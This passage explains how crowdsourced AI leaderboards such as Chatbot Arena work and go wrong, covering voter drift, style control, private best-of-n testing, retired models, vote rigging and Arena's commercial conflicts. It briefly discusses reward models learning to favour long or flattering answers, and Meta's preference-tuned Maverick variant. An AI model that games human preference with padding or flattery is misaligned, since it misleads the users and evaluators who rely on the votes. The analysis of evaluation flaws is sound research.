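Otherwise, the voter picks the better answer. If the threshold r rises, more battles end in "both bad", but which answer is better doesn't change. Closer scrutiny would have a similar effect, because a voter who notices more flaws rates the same answer lower. A higher threshold and closer scrutiny are therefore indistinguishable from the votes.

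#### Other possible causes

The models were fixed, but the rise could have had other causes. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have run the same model with different settings, and harsher voters might have joined the site. The voting page also changed many times. The researchers repeated the calculation in ways that should have made the rise disappear if one of these was the cause.

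| Possible cause | Votes or adjustment used | Rise in "both bad" votes per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Adjusted for language, code, maths and seven measures of difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Harder requests | Only easy, single-turn requests in English | 1.30 |
| Different model settings | Only models that anyone can download | 2.12 |
| Different model settings | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
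| Changes to the page | Only changes within periods when the page stayed the same | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Each voter compared with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise remained in every case. Newcomers also became harsher over time, with people's first recorded votes on the same pair becoming 1.25 points more likely to be "both bad" each month. This fits the idea that people get used to better AI, including AI they use elsewhere. The effect doesn't seem to be immediate, since voters weren't harsher just after seeing a strong model.

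Changes in the requests are the hardest cause to rule out. The data contain no text, so the researchers relied on difficulty labels, and requests can become more demanding in ways those labels miss. Voters were identified by network address, which several people may share. Most pairs were in use for only a few months, so the long-term trend comes from joining many short periods. Pairs with at least six months of votes had a smaller rise, 1.10 points a month.

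Because of the steady rise, voters didn't judge better models more favorably. The researchers estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, but "both bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

#### What the drift does to ratings

Ratings may drift even when voters' preferences between models stay the same, depending on how an arena counts "both bad" votes. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and 36% of all votes are ties or "both bad", each counted as half a win. Its lead is about 75 rating points. If the share of "both bad" votes then rises by 14 percentage points, about as much as it did from January to August 2024, and the share of decisive votes falls by the same amount, the lead shrinks to about 58 points, even though the model still wins two-thirds of decisive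 votes. This is another reason to leave "both bad" votes out of the ratings.

"Both bad" votes still contain useful information about failures, but arena operators can't compare them across years without an adjustment. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the arena as a reference. If "both bad" votes become more common in battles between those models, the change must come from something other than the models, and operators can subtract it from other models' results.

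They tested this on 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes. Analyzed separately, 17 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated the monthly change in battles that didn't involve it and subtracted that from the model's own change. This removed most of the drift, reducing the average rise to 0.19 points, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

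Unchanged models still receive new requests, which may be getting harder. A stricter reference would be a fixed set of stored battles, such as the same two frog games, shown to new visitors each month. Judging a stored battle leaves visitors less time for their own requests, and the number of votes an arena needs depends on how soon its operators want to notice a change. With the error rates Lee used, detecting a rise from 15.5% to 23.3% takes about 535 votes in each period. Detecting a single month's rise of 1.71 points takes about 10,500 votes in each month, so a small arena should check only once or twice a year.

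Chen and colleagues also suggest asking visitors in every battle both which output is better and whether each is acceptable. A visitor could then say that game B is the better of two bad games, which the usual four buttons don't allow. The researchers don't recommend removing all the drift, because people's needs may really have grown. A developer deciding whether a frog game is good enough to release today needs today's standard, while one checking whether a model has got worse since last year needs a fixed standard.

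## Do votes reward quality or appearance?

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that most voters share, and one likely bias is a preference for qualities that are easy to see. Someone comparing two chat answers notices immediately which is longer, which has headings and bullet points, and which sounds more confident. Checking which answer is correct takes work, and sometimes requires knowledge that the voter came to the site to find.

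Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, describes an Arena vote in which the voter preferred a wrong answer to a correct one. The wrong answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against 64).

### How style control works

In 2024 the Chatbot Arena team wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high while Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that then ran the site, tested one explanation by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

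P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headings and bold text. Each γ is a weight that the software estimates from the votes, together with the models' strengths. The difference in length is relative:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 520-token answer therefore counts as almost the same length as a 500-token one (a difference of 0.02), while a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one (0.33). The software then rescales each feature to make the weights comparable.

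The fit can separate style from strength because the same models meet many times, and neither model always writes the longer answer. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the fit assigns that advantage to length. The adjusted θ then estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
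|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points and would beat an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. Each kind of formatting adds only 3 to 5 points. The estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large when the fit leaves out length, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

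The adjustment changed the ranking considerably below first place:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Length continued to affect votes in 2025. Its weight was still 0.238 in April, and LMArena (2025) found the style weights fairly stable in votes from that April to July. Length had a similar effect among different users on a rival platform. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

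Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but the leaderboard history it released in 2026 has no style-controlled version for websites, images or video. Counting headings and bold text would not capture much of a frog game's style. The equivalent features in a game are colours, animation and the title screen, which are harder to measure and which the user may have asked for.

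### Does the adjustment remove quality too?

Headings can help a reader find the relevant part of an answer, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. A longer answer may contain a worked explanation that also made the model more likely to get the sum right. A fit that adjusts for length can't separate the effect of length on votes from that of the explanation, so it may subtract some real quality along with the padding, a problem LMSYS acknowledged.

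Suppose model A leads model B by 70 points and its answers are, on average, one standard deviation longer. With the 2024 weight, style control cuts the lead to about 27 points. The smaller lead is fairer if the extra text is all padding, and the larger one if it is all useful. The fairest figure is probably between the two, which is a good reason to publish both rankings.

Tone is also hard to separate from quality. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But LMArena's example of a negative answer also gets a riddle wrong, saying a girl has seven sisters when she has one. A voter could have rejected that answer for the mistake rather than the tone.

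Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena's example is a rude but correct reply that Egypt was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. Perhaps these answers did well because bluntness was often the right response to a trick question.

A model's formatting can depend on how the platform runs it. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini formatted their answers inconsistently when used through the API, and it chose not to add formatting instructions. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, but also adjusting for length and loading time left it in ninth, so the choice of features can matter as much as the decision to adjust.

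An arena could measure the effect of formatting on votes with a randomised experiment. It would make plain and formatted copies of one answer, with the same words, randomly assign voters to see one copy or the other beside the same rival answer, and compare the win rates. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials wouldn't show whether voters are wrong to prefer a formatted answer, since they may find it easier to use.

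### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". Companies could already test unreleased versions privately on the site, but here Meta promoted a released model with a different model's rating.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also promised to change its policies and test the released version.

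*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. It ranked second without style control and fifth with it. The released version entered in 32nd place. The Decoder cautioned that rating differences between models were often marginal, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in strength.

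Length and formatting alone can't easily explain the gap between fifth and 32nd. If they did, style control should have brought the experimental version close to the released one. Either voters liked something the adjustment didn't measure, or the experimental version was also better in other ways.

Tone may have won some of the votes. When LMArena added tone and emoji to the adjustment, the experimental version and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. The estimated weight for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), so emoji probably didn't win votes.

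LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reported that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Charts and correctness in data-analysis reports

Readers of a data-analysis report can see its charts and tables at once, but it may take an expert to find a mistake in the statistics. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for such reports. A user uploads data and a request, and two AI agents each analyse the data and write a report. The user chooses one of the two models to compete but doesn't learn which report it wrote until after voting. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, and Claude Opus 5 came first.

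Users could also give reasons, and 1,751 votes had at least one. The most common was "More complete" (60.9%), followed by "More accurate" (48.5%), "Better charts" (31.8%), "Better report" (23.8%), "Better code" (18.2%) and "Faster" (11.1%). The accuracy figure is encouraging, but it only reflects which report users believed was more accurate, and they may not have checked.

The researchers also measured nine features of each analysis and report. The odds ratios below come from a fit that includes all nine features, along with the models' identities and the position on the page. Each ratio shows how much the odds of winning change when a report has one standard deviation more of that feature than its rival.

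| Feature | Win rate of the report with more | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.68 | 1.36 to 2.14 |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.59 | 1.29 to 1.99 |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.58 | 1.34 to 1.91 |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.24 | 1.01 to 1.57 |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.08 | 0.74 to 1.55 |
| Words | 68.3% | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.26 |
| Pages | 50.4% | 0.73 | 0.45 to 1.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.68 means that the report with more figures would win about 63% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. Longer reports won more often, but the advantage disappeared once the fit accounted for the other features. Users may have preferred longer reports for their extra tables and charts rather than their extra words. The interval for word count is too wide to rule out an effect of length.

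As in chat, appearance and quality are hard to separate here. A second chart may show a pattern that the first didn't. In one task about housing prices, the recorded reason for the winning vote mentioned regression diagnostics and cross-validation, which tests whether a model's predictions hold up on data it hasn't seen. Those checks are a sensible reason to prefer a longer, slower analysis.

The finding about running time also seems to cover only pairs in which both analyses finished. Some users stopped the slower agent after the faster one finished, and 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes, so the votes may be missing the most impatient users.

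#### When the better charts are in the worse report

Sun and colleagues gave 500 of the report pairs to three LLM judges to find cases where one report had better charts and the other was more correct. The judges agreed on 37 such pairs. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 25 to 29.

In one case, the user preferred a survival analysis with stronger charts. Two of the judges preferred the other analysis because it handled censoring properly, allowing for subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended. It also didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. A user without statistical training could easily miss both points.

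With only 37 pairs, though, people's true rate could be from about 25% to 56%, so they may have had no overall preference for the better charts. The LLM judges' higher scores are also partly circular, because the same judges decided which report was more correct, when an independent statistician would have been a better choice.

The 500 pairs may not be typical either. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time in that sample, but 57.2% of the time across all the votes. They chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time in the sample and 50.4% across all the votes. Differences this large would be very unlikely if the sample were random. The paper's main finding, that people chose the report with more figures 13 percentage points more often than the LLM judges did, comes from the same sample, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

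### Do other voters choose differently?

Chatbot Arena's early voters were often programmers and AI enthusiasts, so their taste for long, formatted answers might have been unusual. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese platform that looked for voters outside the technical community by advertising on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In a sample of about 2,000 requests, 68% were for information, 13% for writing and only 8% concerned programming.

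The ranking differed from those of technical users. Many leading models were hard to separate because they all handled these requests well, and the Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, weren't near the top. Language may explain Claude's position better than the type of voter does, since Claude had a similar weakness in Chatbot Arena's Chinese category.

Ties and "both bad" votes were also less common, making up 15% of the total compared with 36% in a Chatbot Arena sample. The researchers think this is mostly because their page lets people choose between "better" and "much better".

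When the researchers applied the same style control as LMSYS, the models' scores moved closer together, and some models that wrote long or heavily formatted answers fell from the top. The link between style and votes is therefore not limited to English-speaking programmers. But the researchers warn against concluding that style caused the votes, because the well-formatted answers in a sample they read also tended to be more thorough.

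Users' patience differed between platforms. On one platform, users strongly preferred models that answered quickly to early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the platform gave the slower models a separate mode. In DSArena and on Scale AI's platform, slower outputs tended to win. Someone who has uploaded a dataset has more reason to wait than someone with a quick question.

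#### Experts and lay voters

Isolating the effect of expertise would require experts and lay people to judge the same outputs under the same conditions. Arena's Expert leaderboard is instead based on prompts that expert contributors wrote, so a model may rank differently there because the requests are harder.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had language models write deliberately flawed answers, then compared the judgements of crowd workers, experts and LLM judges. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, they knew which answers were false without relying on another judge's opinion.

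Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and presents that figure as the share that were wrong. This claim is too strong because careful judges often disagree with each other too, mostly about whether to call a tie, as the experts in WebDevJudge showed. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are low quality.

Expertise may matter most for faults that people without training can't see, such as a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. By contrast, almost anyone who plays a game can discover that its frog drowns on every log.

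### What a model learns from the votes

A reward model usually learns from preference labels by reducing this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))]

Here r is the reward model's score for an output. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score for each output in place of a strength for each model. If winners tend to be longer, the reward model will learn to score long answers higher, whatever the voters' reasons were.

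Length bias does more harm in training than in a ranking. In a ranking, a bias of 43 points per standard deviation of length only distorts the scores of answers that already exist. A model in training can learn to gain those points by writing longer answers, and adding three paragraphs is easier than getting more facts right. Once its answers are longer than any in the voting data, the reward model has to extrapolate, and it may keep rewarding length well past the point where people would lose patience.

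The experimental version of Maverick, the clearest public example of a model customised for human preference, gave long, heavily formatted answers. LMArena didn't explain in its statement how Meta customised the model, so the link to training on votes is an inference. Chi and colleagues' experiment with websites is more direct evidence, since the copy trained on a code-only reward wrote more code.

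The evidence that votes reward flattery is weaker. Answers with a very positive tone usually beat neutral ones; LMArena's example of such an answer begins by calling the user's question "very specific and delightful". Once LMArena accounted for length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to favor praise, but it seems more likely to learn to favor long-winded answers. Measuring tone may miss subtler flattery, though, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

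Style control doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects the ratings but not the labels. A developer can make a similar correction by including a separate length term when fitting the reward model and dropping it when scoring new outputs. Like style control, this may penalise a model for a useful explanation.

LLM judges aren't a safe replacement for the voters. *Style Outweighs Substance* examined methods that train models on preferences and found that LLM judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of the models' behaviour. A model could therefore win more votes from such a judge without improving on those measures.

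Wedgwood and colleagues found that on academic questions from Reddit, people tended to prefer shorter, more informal answers, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Training on GPT-5.1's choices would then make answers longer than these readers want. But this result needs checking, because people and GPT-5.1 agreed only about 30% of the time on the Reddit data, and random choices would agree about half the time. Accidentally swapping the preferred and rejected answers could explain this low agreement, and would also reverse the finding about length.

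Sun and colleagues suggest combining people's preferences with automated checks or LLM judgements of whether an analysis is correct. Checking correctness would be easier for many programs than for data-analysis reports, because a developer can test a program directly. For the frog game, the training reward could include a test of whether a player can cross the river, so that a painted title screen couldn't make up for an unwinnable game.

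## How can developers and voters distort the rankings?

Even if every vote is honest, a developer can inflate its rating by entering many versions of a model under codenames and releasing the one that scores highest. Voters can distort a ranking more directly by working out which model is which and voting for a favourite.

The best-known criticism of developers' influence is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), which argued that Chatbot Arena favoured a few large companies. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the team began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena replied publicly, accepting some recommendations and disputing most of the main claims.

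### Testing many versions in private

Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 random battles from the site and counted the unreleased models in them. Meta had 27, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. It had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten and Reka, a small company, had one. The researchers found none from universities.

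They also point to November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Google is unlikely to have developed a new model in that week, so it was probably testing several at once.

Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before that period, and that its four private entries on the main site were part of their study. Both accounts could be true, but a developer won't enter several versions if it doesn't know that it may. Arena promised to state the permission explicitly in future, which suggests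 that it hadn't been clear.

In its first response, Arena said it prevented developers from reporting their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model they released. Willison thought this missed the most interesting point, which was that a company could submit dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. Arena's rule should stop a company from advertising one model with another's score, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing which model to release this way.

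### How much does picking the best version add?

Suppose a company tests ten versions that are equally good, and the standard error of each rating is 10 points. That takes about 1,200 decisive votes per version. By luck, some versions will score too high and others too low. The best score will be too high by an average of

expected excess = standard error × m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws it is 1.54, so the winner's rating is about 15 points too high, although it is no better than the other nine. In November 2026, only 14 points separated first place from third on Arena's overall board.

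| Versions tested | Excess with a standard error of 10 | Excess with a standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives conflicting figures of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20 versions. By the formula above, the first gain would require scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second would require 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves, so the result was not evidence about the real site.

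Arena itself estimated that picking the best result inflates the score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this. If a third of the votes are ties, 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 50 would score 11 or 12 points too high.

The researchers also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped. The gap was indeed ordinary noise, since two identical models measured this precisely would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that keeps the higher score benefits from this noise, so the experiment still supports the researchers' argument.

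They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

This matters because Arena's other defence was that private testing helps companies find their best models, which benefits everyone. Suppose the ten versions do differ, with true strengths that have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error is still 10. The best score will then be about 22 points above the average version's true strength. Half of that gain comes from choosing a better model and half from luck. A rival that enters only one version gets neither benefit. "Better" here also means better at winning votes, so if voters reward long answers, the company may have chosen the version that writes the longest ones.

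#### How fresh votes remove the excess

The winner's luck is in the votes that the company used to choose it. New votes on the same version are as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so a rating based only on them has no expected excess. If the arena keeps the old votes too, the excess shrinks as they become a smaller share of the total:

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

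If 1,200 old votes inflate a rating by 15 points, 1,200 new votes reduce the excess to about 8 points, and 10,800 reduce it to 1.5. The effect fades, as Arena says, but the rating is most inflated around the model's launch, when it probably gets the most attention. Discarding the old votes removes the excess immediately but widens the confidence interval until new votes arrive.

When the paper appeared, Arena published a new model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. It then promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would call the score provisional until 2,000 more votes had come in after release. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the pre-release votes still count toward the score.

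In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena didn't explain why in the changelog, so the reason may have had nothing to do with selection.

### Who gets the battles and the data?

Singh and colleagues found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of battles. The peak was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. Arena replied that this followed from its policy of favouring the best models, whoever made them.

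The ranking method corrects for uneven pairing, so appearing more often doesn't by itself raise a model's rating. It does give the developer more data. A company that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from its battles. Testing more versions also brings in more data. In the researchers' own trial, going from one version to three raised the share of prompts they received from 5.9% to 19.4%.

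The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%. Arena objected to an earlier claim that open models made up only 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The earlier claim had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

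#### Does the data help a developer win?

To find out, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena battles. An LLM judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
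|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena replied that this is weak evidence about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test with no human votes. That is a fair reason to doubt that the leaderboard gain would be as large, but some gain is easier to believe, partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

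Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would probably miss a real improvement in answering open questions. If people elsewhere ask similar questions, some of what the model learned would help them too. A separate set of chat requests, judged by other people, would better test whether the training only helped on the arena.

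### Models retired without notice

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had officially listed 47 models as retired but had cut 205 of 243 models to almost no battles without telling their developers. Open models were removed from battles modestly more often, at 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models, compared with about 80% of proprietary ones.

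Retiring a model can distort a ranking if visitors' requests change later. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, the first common early on and the second common later. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D retired halfway through, its early losses stayed in the record and it could not offset them with later wins. The final order was completely different from the order when all four models kept competing.

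Those win rates are extreme, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure its size on the real site. But the mix of requests there does change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian and retired early may be rated too low.

In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the number of retirements. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

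### What Arena changed

The researchers made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted only part of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's position |
|---|---|
| Publish every private test score permanently | It ranks only models that the public can use |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers test different numbers of versions "depending on their needs" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | It promised clearer information, not equal shares |
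| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | It still favours new and leading models |
| List every retired model | It keeps a public list on GitHub |

The wording about developers' needs comes from Arena's FAQ, which in 2026 mentions no limit, so the selection that the researchers objected to most is still allowed. Readers now get a warning about it but still can't see how many versions the winner beat.

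### Coordinated voting

Keeping models anonymous works only if voters can't recognise them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found they could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, they estimated that about a thousand coordinated votes could change the leaderboard if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) put the number in the hundreds. Neither estimate is evidence that anyone has manipulated the live leaderboard this way.

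A small number of votes can change the rankings because neighbouring models have similar ratings and coordinated votes all push the same way. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 battles against evenly matched opponents. Another 300 wins would raise its rating by about 10 points. On a leaderboard where it had only 1,000 votes, 30 more wins would have the same effect. Careless votes do much less damage because they mostly cancel out.

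Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences, which make an attack slower and more expensive:

- **Bot checks** make it harder to vote automatically.
- **Rate limits** restrict how quickly one source can vote.
- **Login** ties votes to an account, so the arena can see a person's whole record and remove it if necessary.
- **Anomaly detection** looks for voting patterns that ordinary visitors would be unlikely to produce.

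The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users. The researchers said login and a further bot check were planned. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

Each defence also has drawbacks. A login page will put off some casual visitors, who may have different tastes from those who sign up. An anomaly filter can remove honest voters with unusual preferences, and if it does so often, the ranking will make voters look more unanimous than they are. Arena's announcement of its filter doesn't include the number of votes the filter removed or its effect on the ratings.

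Design Arena says it gives every comparison equal weight, "with no filtering or editorial adjustment". This policy prevents the company from quietly dropping votes it dislikes, but it also makes suspicious votes count as much as any others. The site may block bots before they vote, though its methodology page doesn't mention this.

### When the ranked companies are also the customers

Arena makes money by selling evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. In June 2026 Angelopoulos announced that Arena's annualized revenue had reached $100 million within eight months of launching its business service. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the money came from AI Evaluations, which gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses based on feedback from Arena's users. Customers pay according to how much they use, so the revenue isn't guaranteed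 to recur.

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Design Arena also sells evaluation to developers it ranks.

Arena has a conflict of interest. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the investment research firm Sacra argues that Arena's business depends on buyers believing that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard, yet the laboratories that compete on it also pay for private testing. Sacra says this overlap can damage trust even if the scoring is sound.

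An arena could favour a customer without inventing votes by giving it more private tests, showing its models more often, or retiring rival models sooner. It could also choose a filter or style adjustment that suits the customer. Each of these decisions can have an innocent explanation, so favouritism is hard to prove or rule out.

Arena responds that its rules are public and apply to every developer. Angelopoulos describes the platform as "free and independent" and says it works with laboratories openly. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI in real use, and that it was beginning to fill that role.

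Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, since few companies would pay for evaluations that nobody trusted. This deters obvious cheating well, but is less effective against small favours that outsiders would never notice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether payment affects ratings, because its data end in April 2025, before AI Evaluations launched that September.

### What outsiders can check

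Arena releases part of its anonymised voting data, including prompts, outcomes and the models in each battle. Anyone can use this data and the company's published ranking code to recalculate the ratings and see how much they depend on choices such as how to count ties or whether to adjust for style. They can also look for pairs of models with surprising results. Old copies of the leaderboard show when a model's vote count stopped growing, which can be a sign that it was retired without an announcement.

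Outsiders can use these checks to confirm that Arena did the arithmetic correctly on the votes it released, but not to tell whether those votes are representative of the rest or whether the filters removed the right ones. They also can't see the scores of private versions that companies abandoned. Without knowing at least how many versions there were, they can't calculate how much of a new model's rating is likely to be luck.

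Singh and colleagues had to supplement the public data with battles they collected from the live site and with Cohere's private records of nearly 200,000 arena conversations. An independent researcher with enough patience could also collect battles, but would need a developer's help to get private records. Even with both sources, the researcher couldn't tell what Arena's customers buy or whether they receive special treatment. To find out, an auditor would need access to the company's contracts and its full record of private tests.
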